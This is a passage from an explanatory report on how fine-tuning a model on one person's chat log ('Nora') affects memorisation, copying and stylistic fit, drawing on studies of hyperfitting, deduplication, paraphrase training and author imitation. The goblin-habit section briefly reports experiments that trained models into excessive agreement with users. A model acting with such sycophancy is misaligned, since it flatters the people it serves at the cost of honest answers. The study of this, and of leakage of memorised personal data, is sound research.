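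The hyperfitted models used only greedy decoding, and sampling could also change how much they copy. According to Xiong and colleagues, random sampling generally reveals more memorised text than greedy decoding, and one study found that it nearly doubled the risk of leaking such text.

### Why the writing improved

Hyperfitting made the models far more confident. For the smaller Llama, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the average probability of the top-ranked token rose from 48% to 74%.

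An example from the paper helps explain how the held-out loss can get worse while the writing gets better. After "Manchester" in a text about Manchester City, the original model gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. Hyperfitting changed these to 92.8% and 2.0%, which raised the loss on the actual word, "City", from about 1.6 to 3.9 nats. Yet "Manchester United" is a good continuation, and neither word occurs in the hyperfitting data, so the model must have learned the phrase in pretraining.

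Greater confidence alone cannot explain the improvement, because greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, however large its lead. Training must therefore change which tokens rank first. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesise that reaching a very low training loss teaches a model to rank suitable tokens first, even on new text.

*Beyond Temperature* (2026) found that hyperfitting changes how a model ranks candidate tokens. It also compared hyperfitted models with standard models adjusted to the same low entropy. The standard models' output was less varied, with a type-token ratio (distinct tokens divided by total tokens) of only 0.40. Lowering the temperature is therefore no substitute for hyperfitting, because it never changes the order of the tokens. The comparison doesn't test whether either kind of model has learned a particular writer's style.

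Other results suggest that the training data controlled the output less than one might expect. When Carlsson and colleagues trained models on the same passages in a different order, the models differed in about 30% of their top-ranked tokens. A Llama model hyperfitted on news also got better ratings on fiction prompts (59.3%) than one hyperfitted on fiction (41.0%). The judges rated quality rather than resemblance to the training texts, so a model could score well even if it had learned little of their style.

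### Hyperfitting on very few examples

In another experiment, Carlsson and colleagues reduced the number of passages for TinyLlama while keeping the number of updates at 5,000. With 16 passages and batches of eight, the model trained on each passage 2,500 times. Its type-token ratio over 96 tokens stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the original model in the shorter of the two writing tests. With eight passages, the ratio dropped sharply, possibly because every batch contained the same eight passages.

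The ratio only measures repetition within a text, so it can't show that 16 examples are enough to teach a model to write. The human-written texts in the study scored about 0.74, so a model that recited a training story could also score well. The researchers did not report human ratings or copying rates for this experiment. Sixteen replies would also be far too few to show how often Nora does anything.

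The hyperfitting study does not show how much a model's replies to the same chat message vary. As a rough estimate, if every token in an 11-token reply had the smaller Llama's average top-token probability, sampling at temperature 1 would produce the most probable reply in about 4% of attempts after hyperfitting, compared with 0.03% before. The real figure could be much higher, because these averages come from human-written texts and a model often assigns higher probabilities to text it has generated itself. If five friends ask Nora's model about its weekend, they may get nearly the same answer.

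### Which weights and which tasks

Memorisation also depends on which weights are trained. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah et al., 2022) compared updating all the weights, updating only the last layer, and adding adapters, which are small trainable modules inside an otherwise frozen model. At the same perplexity, training only the last layer led to by far the most memorisation, even though it changes fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so reducing the number of trainable weights does not reliably prevent memorisation. Full fine-tuning and small adapters gave the best balance between perplexity and memorisation.

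All three methods also went through a phase in which memorisation kept increasing but the model neither overfitted nor improved on new text. Several versions of Nora's model may therefore have almost the same held-out loss but very different amounts of memorised text, in which case the earliest is the safest choice. Mireshghallah and colleagues measured memorisation by how many training examples an attack could identify, so their results show how much the weights reveal about the data, not how often a chatbot repeats it.

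*Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks* (2021) found a clearer benefit from training very few weights. It tested prompt-tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a short series of vectors placed before the input. Full fine-tuning could memorise even random associations between words, generally within about 20,000 updates, while prompt-tuning took more than 200,000 to make any real progress on them. Prompt-tuning still generalised almost as well as full fine-tuning on simple tasks, but not on tasks that combined several operations. Writing in lower case, as Nora does, is probably a simple task in this sense, but her habit of answering an unwise plan with a dry question may not be.

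Memorisation also depends on the fine-tuning task. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned for dialogue and summarisation memorised much more than those fine-tuned for sentiment analysis or question answering. They explain the difference using sparse coding, a theory that describes data as combinations of a small number of features. One interpretation is that a sentiment label depends on a few features of the input, while a good summary or reply can depend on almost any detail. They also found that memorisation correlates strongly with how a model spreads its attention over the input.

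This is one of the few results that include conversation, and it suggests that findings from classification tasks underestimate the risk for Nora's model. It is less useful for predicting how often her model would repeat memorised lines in an ordinary chat.

### Variety after ordinary fine-tuning

Models can become less varied without thousands of repetitions. Klypa and Cherednichenko found this in both story writing and short prompts after fine-tuning on a standard instruction dataset. They measured the overlap between answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what Nora's friends would notice than the variety of words within one long text. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the overlap between the 12-billion-weight Mistral model's stories, from 11.4 to 22.5 on a 100-point scale. Overlap also rose for four of the other five models. It fell from 24.9 to 22.3 for Qwen-3-8B, probably because that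 model's earlier training made it start reasoning step by step even when asked for a story.

Losing variety did not always make the output worse. A judge model rated the quality of Mistral's stories at 3.9 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 4.8 after. One of the training methods compared reduced overlap on short prompts to 2.9, but the quality score fell to 2.0.

Klypa and Cherednichenko designed a loss called TOFU to keep more of the useful variety. It combines GEM with a factor that reduces the updates for tokens the model already predicts well:

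g = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × ln p

Here p is the probability of the correct token, and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, a token with p = 0.95 gets less than 1% of the usual update, while one with p = 0.1 gets about 122%. The updates therefore come less from common patterns the model already predicts confidently and more from patterns it has not learned yet. On the short prompts, the Mistral model's overlap with TOFU was 21.2, less than half the figure for the standard loss, and the quality score fell only from 4.2 to 4.0.

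It is hard to predict whether this would make Nora's model copy less. The smaller updates could keep the probability of the van line from getting close to 1. But the loss also gives extra weight to rare patterns like that line, so the model might start memorising it sooner.

### Training a model to avoid copied wording

A more direct approach is to find the text a model has memorised and train it to prefer another wording. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, did this for text from pretraining:

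1. They took the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and had the model generate the next 32.
2. They compared each continuation with the original using ROUGE-L and kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, rewrote each passage in different words with the same meaning.
4. They trained the original model to prefer the paraphrase, y, to the memorised passage, x.

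The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts. Its loss for each pair is

L = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(y) / p_ref(y)) − ln(p(x) / p_ref(x))])

p is the probability from the model in training, and p_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. β is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the memorised passage a million times less probable while leaving the paraphrase unchanged. The loss then falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on the change in one text relative to the other, so the model can also reduce it by making both less probable, as long as the memorised passage falls further.

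With the method, the smaller Llama 3.1 could largely reproduce 1.6% of book passages, down from 15.6%, and 21.6% of web passages, down from 33.4%. In creative writing, without existing text in the prompt, the share of 11-token sequences that also occurred in the Pile fell from 17.3% to 12.9%.

Fine-tuning on the paraphrases alone was much less effective. It left 11.8% of the book passages reproducible and did not reduce the overlap in creative writing. Using random passages instead of memorised ones was also less effective, leaving 12.6% of the book passages reproducible. Training apparently had to present the memorised wording as the worse choice.

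The method lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 58.0% to 53.5%, and its success at quoting famous books and poems on request from 26.5% to 1.5%. To keep the ability to quote, Chen and colleagues trained another model with an instruction that either allowed or forbade copying, and mixed in general preference data. When copying was allowed, this model's success at quoting was 27.5%, close to the 28.0% before training. When copying was forbidden, its reproduction of web text fell from 19.9% to 7.6%, but the quality score for its answers to general requests also fell, from 32.8 to 23.9. The memorised text was evidently still in the weights, and the instruction controlled whether the model used it.

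Nora's model would need a modified version of the method. Someone would first have to find the lines it reproduces too often, excluding catchphrases it uses no more often than she does. Getting suitable paraphrases would be harder. A general assistant might rewrite the van line as "I would recommend accepting it, as you could always sell it in March." Training the model to prefer that sentence would discourage copying but also teach it to stop sounding like Nora. Paraphrases in her style would avoid this, but producing them requires a model that can already imitate her.

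The method may also be poorly suited to short replies. In the smaller Llama's stories, the overlap in 11-token sequences fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, but the overlap in five-token sequences fell only from 99.0% to 98.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to depart from a memorised passage only after reproducing a long stretch of it, and most of Nora's replies would end before then.

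## Experiments on the variety of the training data

Changing the training data can also affect how much a model copies. But advice to make the data "more diverse" can mean at least five different things, and results for one may not apply to the others.

| Kind of variety | A log with little of it | A log with a lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct replies | Nora uses 50 different replies in total | She uses 1,000 |
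| Wording | She turns down every invitation with the same sentence | She says no in many ways |
| Topics | Every chat is about trains | The chats cover trains, cooking, work and more |
| Contexts | Every example has the same friend and the same opening instruction | Friends, situations and instructions vary |
| Absence of duplicates | An invitation she pasted into twelve chats appears twelve times | It appears once |

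Most of these can change independently. Nora could send 1,000 different replies about trains, or paste one joke into chats on twenty topics. But the number of distinct replies multiplied by the average number of copies always equals the size of the log, so a log of 1,000 replies with 50 distinct ones averages 20 copies of each. To reduce the number of distinct replies, an experiment has to add copies, shrink the log or fill the space with someone else's messages.

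The effect of distinct replies is hard to isolate in these experiments because other factors changed along with variety. Raghavendra and colleagues found that errors in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, but their larger training sets had more examples as well as more variety. When Carlsson and colleagues cut the number of passages to 16, they kept the number of updates fixed, so the model saw each passage more often. Both sets of results also concern formatting errors and repetition within a text, not copying.

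### Duplicates

The effect of duplicates on copying is much clearer. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained three models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. In the original version, one 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times. They made a second version by removing pages that nearly matched other pages, and a third by removing repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token copy of the training text.

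| Training text | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated stretches removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Removing duplicates cut copying to about a tenth of its previous level or less after one epoch, and the models still predicted new text about as well. Duplicates also increased copying when the researchers used prompts. Given the opening of a duplicated training page, the original model closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time.

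Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that, on average, models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If the rate follows a power law over that range, it rises with the cube of the number of copies, so doubling the copies multiplies it by about eight. Doubling the number of epochs only tripled the rate in the model they tested.

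The models generated repeated sequences far less often than they appeared in training, and almost never generated sequences that appeared once, so this steep increase does not mean that they overused repeated text. Similarly, a model could reproduce Nora's catchphrases 1,000 times as often as her rare lines and still use the catchphrases less than she does, which would not be parroting by the definition used here.

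### Duplicates in fine-tuning data

Both of those studies concern pretraining. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled repetition during fine-tuning. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 other examples, including each address or number 1 to 50 times, and trained four small models for three epochs. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether it produced the right one.

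Models differed widely in how many copies of an address or number they needed in order to reproduce it. With ten copies of each, Gemma 2 produced 88.1% of the addresses and numbers and Llama 3.2 produced 64.4%. Gemma 3 stayed near zero with ten copies but reached 61.7% with 50. The ten-copy and 50-copy groups contained different addresses and numbers, so the researchers also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 items and varied the number of copies. It produced none after training on one copy of each, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after 50.

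An email address is hard to guess, so these completions are good evidence of memorisation. However, the experiment did not measure style or how often the models would produce the addresses in ordinary conversation. The single-copy result is mildly reassuring for Nora's van line, which occurs once. But her log would make up all of her fine-tuning data, whereas the added items were about a tenth of the data in the experiment, and she might train for more than three epochs.

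Low-rank fine-tuning does not always prevent memorisation. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared generated text with the training data at several levels of duplication and concluded that low-rank fine-tuning limits direct memorisation. But Noor and colleagues also used it, and their models memorised many of the repeated items. In their tests, only differentially private training, which limits each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise, prevented every completion. It also lowered Llama's accuracy from 79% to 47% at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

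### Why removing duplicates is difficult in chat

The usual methods for removing duplicates work poorly on short messages. In one news collection that Lee and colleagues cleaned, 90% of the examples had fewer than 50 tokens. Their exact-match method needed a match of 50 tokens, so it could not detect these examples even if they were identical. Almost all of Nora's replies would also be too short for it.

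Their method for near-duplicates first looks for pairs of texts that share many five-word sequences. It measures the overlap as

J = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text

The chance that it flags a pair for closer comparison is

P = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

If Nora sends the van line again with "april" instead of "march", the two replies share five of seven distinct sequences, so J is 0.71 and P is about 42%. If she changes both instances of "it" to "them", every five-word sequence contains a changed word, so J falls to zero and the method never flags the pair. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that removing duplicates reduces memorisation, but noted that methods fast enough for huge datasets always miss some duplicates.

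Removing too many repeated lines can also damage the style. Nora wrote "text me when you get home or else" nine times in her training log, or in 0.9% of her replies. If only one copy is kept, the rate falls to 0.1%, and a model that learns the cleaned log perfectly will use the line about a ninth as often as she does. It is better to remove pasted invitations and duplicates accidentally created when the chats were exported, and keep lines that Nora typed again on purpose.

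### The same content in different words

Small changes in wording do little to prevent memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into 100 books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books for one epoch. In most runs, each passage appeared ten times, either as identical copies or as one original and nine copies with some tokens replaced. They then tested whether they could use the model's loss to distinguish the original passages from similar ones it had never seen. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

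| Copies in the training books | Score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten identical | 0.90 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.87 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.68 |

With four replacements, the altered copies kept about 90% of the improvement from exact repetition. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure for the published version of the research, in which copies with 10% of their content changed kept 60% to 80% of the effect. So Nora's line about selling "it" in March and a later line about selling "them" in March would probably each strengthen the model's memory of the other. However, the test measured whether the model had memorised the passages, not whether it produced them.

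Paraphrases that share only the meaning may have a different effect. For each function a model wrote, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* counted the similar functions in the training data. Functions that the model copied as text had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in wording, compared with 0.2 for the baseline group. Functions that it reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had 83 duplicates in meaning, compared with 14, and fewer than one in wording. When the researchers analysed both counts together for Python, duplicates in wording predicted copied text, but duplicates in meaning did not clearly predict it. This is a correlation in computer code, but it fits the idea that a model can learn repeated content without memorising one version of it.

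*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), however, found that as models become more capable, training on texts with the same meaning changes their weights in increasingly similar ways. Rewording Nora's replies may therefore add less variety for a very capable model than the number of different sentences suggests.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested how paraphrases affect the learning of facts by training models on biographies of invented people. A model that saw each biography in only one wording could memorise the text but still fail to answer questions about the person. It could answer them if the training text stated the same facts in several phrasings and orders.

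Paraphrases can also help models learn from descriptions of behaviour. In *Taken out of Context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that answers in German, without any example conversations. Some models behaved as described when they had to act as the chatbot, but only if the training data contained many rewordings of the description.

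These two experiments measured whether a model could use information without relying on one sentence. Paraphrasing the training data in the same way could help Nora's model learn that her sister lives in Leeds, but it could harm the style, because the model has to learn Nora's own wording. If a general assistant rewrote each of her replies twenty times, most of the training data would be in the assistant's style.

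Variation in Nora's own wording should be more useful. If she turns down invitations in thirty different ways, but always in lower case and usually with a joke, a model can lower its loss on all thirty replies by learning those habits. This is a plausible extension of the results on facts, but neither experiment tested it.

### Fixed instructions and unfamiliar rules

A common claim is that supervised fine-tuning, the kind described so far, makes models memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards the successful ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the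 test. The navigation task used compass directions in training, and "left" and "right" in the test.

All the models started from a version that had already received some supervised fine-tuning. The table shows their results under the new rules after further training with each method. The navigation figures are for individual steps, not whole routes.

| Task | At the start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
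|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples. But these tests measured success under new rules, and a model can fail them without copying any example. The results show that the models applied what they had learned too rigidly, but do not show that they were repeating training examples.

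*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unvaried prompts caused much of this failure. The models were fine-tuned on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. When the test prompt used other names, the models solved none of the puzzles.

In a modified version of the test, the prompt still asked for the new names, but the program accepted only the old ones. A Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the new instruction. That part of the prompt was always the same during training, so the model could solve the puzzles without using it.

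Another version of the training data replaced the four names with random words in every example, and the prompt explained these words. The last column of the table gives the results when only the old names counted, even though the prompt gave new ones.

| Model and training prompts | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Old names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
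| Qwen, varied | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama, fixed | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, varied | 91% | 89% | 91% | 85% | 0% |

The Qwen model trained on varied prompts did better on the new names than one trained with reinforcement learning, which scored between 55% and 76%. The scores are probably somewhat too high for all methods, because Lin and colleagues chose the saved version of each model that did best on these tests.

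The improvement was also limited to the kind of change the models had practised. On a larger grid with two boxes, training on varied prompts lowered the Qwen model's success rate from 19% to 9%. In the card game, varying the values of the face cards during training raised the Llama model's success rate from zero to 64% when they all counted as 5 in the test, but only to 10% when they counted as 12. Training on worked reasoning steps helped much more with these harder cases.

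*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that as models were trained for longer on long chains of reasoning, their performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell and then rose above its starting point. Testing an early version could therefore underestimate how well a model would generalise with more training. For Nora's model, this may conflict with the advice to choose an early version to limit memorisation.

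None of these experiments involved a conversational style, but ignoring a constant part of the prompt could cause similar problems in chat. Suppose every example from Nora's log contains the instruction "You are Nora, talking to Sam". The model may ignore the name and make the private jokes Nora shares with Sam to everyone. Including chats with many friends, with the right name in each prompt, would encourage the model to use the name. It would not necessarily teach the model how Nora writes other kinds of text, such as a wedding toast.

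### A goblin habit in one context

The context in which a model learns a habit can also affect whether the habit stays in that context. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to mention goblins, a habit based on one that OpenAI had found in its own chatbot. They asked a model to mention a goblin in its answers to 10,000 varied user requests, and kept the answers that did. They then trained a separate model on these answers for each of 15 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation.

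They measured how closely the habit stayed tied to its training prompt using a score they call narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. The difference, or narrowness, was only 9.6 percentage points, so the habit had spread widely. In a set of runs with three other training prompts, the models learned the habit just as well, with an average rate of 63.8% under their training prompts, but almost never showed it under others, where the average was 0.4%.

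Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context. Training that changes this persona should affect the model everywhere, while training under an unusual character may affect only that character. To test this, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and measured the distance from the average without one. Across goblin mentions and three other behaviours, training under prompts farther from the default generally produced narrower habits. The mean correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

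They then tried to bring one character closer to the default by training the model, under a prompt for a playful mentor, to give the answers it would give without a system prompt. When they later taught it to mention goblins, the narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points. For excessive agreement with the user, it fell from 26.0 to 5.6. So distance from the default affects how far a habit spreads, though the effect on goblin mentions was modest.

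The researchers also largely confined the habit to its training context by penalising changes to the model's answers when there was no system prompt. With this penalty, the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant still mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under its training prompt, but in only 6.1% under other prompts. The same method could help a company that wants one model to act as Nora in one app and as an ordinary assistant in another.

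This experiment measured a habit of word choice, not copying, and compared different training contexts without varying how many were used. Training on several system prompts at once might make a style appear in more contexts, but these results do not show how many prompts that would take.

### The range of topics

The goblin data also shows that varying the topics does not stop models from learning a habit common to all the answers. The 10,000 requests covered many subjects and the answers differed, but every answer mentioned goblins, and the models learned to mention them in answers to new requests. Similarly, if "bold strategy" appears in most of Nora's training replies because of how they were selected, adding more topics will not make the phrase less frequent.

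Other studies of topic variety mostly measure how useful the answers are. Chu and colleagues cite FLAN, an earlier project where fine-tuning on varied instructions improved performance on new tasks. In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues compared training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange with training on 2,000 how-to examples from wikiHow. The more varied Stack Exchange questions led to more helpful answers. But the two sites also differ in how people ask and answer questions, and the comparison did not measure copying.

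Mukherjee and colleagues ran experiments on personas, which are closer to conversational style. They found that training on one topic could produce similar behaviour on others, so a single topic may be enough for some habits. They did not test whether twenty topics work better than one with the same number of examples.

### Three logs of 1,000 replies

Suppose someone makes three training logs of 1,000 replies each from a much larger collection of Nora's messages. The repetitive log contains 50 distinct replies, each appearing 20 times. In the trains-only log, every reply is distinct and about trains. In the mixed log, every reply is also distinct, with 50 on each of 20 topics.

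| | Repetitive log | Train log | Mixed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct replies | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times the model sees each one in three epochs | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Possible loss reduction from memorising one line, after learning the style | 300 nats | 15 nats | 15 nats |
| Repeated lines in 100 replies from a model that only recites | About 57 | About 5 | About 5 |

The third row uses the earlier estimate that 15 nats of loss per reply remain after the model has learned Nora's style. Memorising a line that appears 20 times removes that loss in 20 places, so it lowers the total loss as much as memorising 20 lines in either of the other logs. The model should therefore memorise lines much sooner when trained on the repetitive log.

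The last row assumes that a model draws whole lines at random from its log. A friend would soon notice that a model was only reciting from the repetitive log, because more than half of its replies would repeat earlier ones. With either of the other logs, only about five replies in 100 would be repeats. A varied log can therefore make parroting harder to notice.

However, the repetitive log can be an accurate record of how Nora writes. If she answers customers at work and really does use 50 standard replies, a model that repeats them at the right rates is imitating her accurately. The same model would be parroting if the 20 copies came from an error in exporting the chats.

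The train log and the mixed log have the same number of distinct replies, but the train log probably has more near-duplicates, such as several complaints about the same delay. A search for exact duplicates would miss these, and training on one could strengthen the model's memory of the others. The train log also gives the model little evidence for separating Nora's general habits from those specific to the topic, so a model trained on it might ask about delays in a conversation about beehives.

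In the mixed log, Nora's habits recur while the subjects change. If she asks a dry question in 20% of replies on every topic, the log contains ten examples in each of twenty subjects instead of 200 about trains. The model should then be less likely to associate the habit with discussing trains. However, the log has fewer examples of how she behaves on any one topic, so the model may not learn a habit that she shows only when she talks about cooking.

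### Measuring copying and style together

None of the experiments described here kept the size of a chat dataset fixed, changed the number of distinct conversations, and measured both copying and stylistic fit. An experiment that did this could use 1,000 training examples in every condition, with one exchange per example and the same number of updates:

| Distinct conversations | Copies of each | Conversations per topic, if there are twenty topics |
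|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 2 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 |

Each row would also have a version in which all the conversations are about one topic, giving six conditions for each speaker. Few people have 1,000 separate exchanges on one subject in their private messages, so the researchers might need to recruit people who post often in both specialist and general forums. They should use at least ten speakers and train several models per condition, because Noor and colleagues' results differed between training runs as well as between models.

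This design still can't separate the effect of the number of distinct conversations from the effect of the number of copies. An extra condition could use 40 of the speaker's conversations once each and fill the remaining 960 places with other people's conversations, labelled with those people's names. If copying falls sharply compared with the condition with 25 copies of each conversation, repetition is probably the main cause. The speaker's text would also make up less of the training data, so the model might learn the style less well.

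Every model would answer the same new messages at temperature 1. The researchers could measure copying with the eight-word test and a completion test. They could measure style with feature rates and a classifier, using topics excluded from every training set.

Each condition would need about 1,140 replies of eight words or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between match rates of 2% and 4%. It would need more if several replies came from the same conversation.

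If more distinct conversations reduce copying but do not improve the fit on new topics, they mainly make the model safer. If training on twenty topics improves the fit while copying stays the same, someone with a limited log should choose messages on many topics, even if that leaves fewer on each. The fit might also get worse as the conversations become more varied, since 1,000 examples may be too few to show how Nora talks in every situation.

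## Models fine-tuned to write like a particular person

Researchers have fine-tuned models on the writing of a philosopher, thirty well-known authors and twelve private individuals, then asked readers or acquaintances to judge the results. These studies show how convincing an imitation can be. It is harder to tell whether the models copied their training text, because the researchers checked for copying in different ways or not at all.

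### A model of Daniel Dennett

Daniel Dennett was an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. In March 2022, with his permission, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023, *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*). The model trained for four epochs on about three million tokens of text. About a seventh of the training segments came from published interviews, the part of the data closest to conversation.

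The researchers asked Dennett ten questions, such as what a self is and whether a robot could have beliefs. He answered each in 40 to 122 words. They then collected four answers to each question from the model at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they never chose answers for their quality. They also standardised the quotation marks and dashes so that typography would not reveal which answers were the model's.

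Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say. The ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of him, instead rated how much each answer resembled a real philosopher's.

| Participants | Number | Correct choices | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
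| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had predicted at least 80% for the experts. If someone recognises Dennett's answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 5

The experts' score corresponds to a k of about 39%, compared with 75% for the predicted score.

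Their success varied by question. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, where 80% and 76% chose correctly. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used their surnames, and some participants noticed. On free will, eight experts chose Dennett's answer and eleven chose one of the model's, which made a standard point from his school of thought. On robots, only five chose Dennett's short answer, in which he joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is to have a baby. He later said he wished he had added a sentence.

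So an imitation can seem more typical of a person than something the person really wrote. Nora's friends might also choose wrongly if they had to pick between a model's reply containing "bold strategy" and an unusual one that she actually sent.

The model reproduced Dennett's manner more reliably than his views. One answer included the claim that nobody can treat a dog badly, which the next sentence contradicted. Experts gave that answer an average rating of 1.20.

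### Was the model parroting Dennett?

When the researchers presented these results, some listeners suggested that the model might be reciting Dennett's own sentences. Schwitzgebel (2022) took this objection seriously in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words*, because experts who chose a recited answer would only be "mistaking Dennett for Dennett".

The researchers first checked the model's answers with Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, after adding the fine-tuning texts to its collection. Turnitin reported 5% similarity overall, below the 10% to 15% usually considered ordinary, and marked no passage as similar to the fine-tuning texts. Because Turnitin's method is secret, the researchers also searched the fine-tuning texts for exact matches with the answers, which totalled 3,240 words. They found five matching strings of seven or more words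 and sixteen of six words.

The longest match, at eleven words, was "in my new book intuition pumps and other tools for thinking", which includes the title of one of Dennett's books. Most of the others were stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a". Turnitin did not flag even the longest match, so its clean result does not mean there was no overlap.

The first commenter on Schwitzgebel's post asked whether Dennett's own answers also overlapped with his earlier work. The post did not give this self-repetition baseline, but the 2023 paper does, using the same search on the 745 words Dennett wrote for the experiment.

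| | Model's answers | Dennett's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different five-word matches | 124 | 18 |
| Per 1,000 words | 38 | 24 |
| Separate phrases of six words or more | 13 | 3 |
| Per 1,000 words | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Longest match | 11 words | 9 words |

The third row merges overlapping strings into single phrases. For example, "is organized in such a way that it" accounts for four of the model's 21 matches. Dennett's three phrases are the title of a neuroscience paper about frogs, a line from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and "has a lot to do with the".

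The model therefore repeated longer phrases about as often as Dennett did, but it had about 60% more five-word matches for its length. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that it might be a "supernormal" Dennett, more inclined to use his favourite phrasings than he was. The evidence for this is weak. A difference this large would arise by chance somewhat less than 10% of the time if the five-word matches were independent, but many of them overlap, so the true figure is probably higher. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 could also have made common phrases more frequent.

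By the definition used here, this is not clear evidence of parroting. But the search could not detect near-copies or old information in new words. One of the model's answers described Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* as due out the following year, although it had come out in 2003. That answer shared no run of six consecutive words with the fine-tuning texts. Similarly, Nora's model could write to a friend that Nora is about to start a job she has had for a year, and a search for copied wording would not find the mistake.

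### Imitating thirty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with human writers from leading US creative-writing programmes. Writers and models received a description of what happens in a passage by a famous author and had to write up to 450 words with the same content in that author's style.

In the first part of the experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 authors, using the same prompt as the human writers, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors.

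The judges were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other readers with college degrees. They compared a human passage with a model's, without knowing which was which, and chose either the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. For the style comparison, they also saw the author's original passage.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. After fine-tuning, the ratio for the trained writers' judgements of style was 8.16, but they did not choose the model eight times as often as the human. The ratio compares the odds of choosing the model's passage with the odds of choosing the human one. Because choosing one means rejecting the other, it equals

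(p / (1 − p))²

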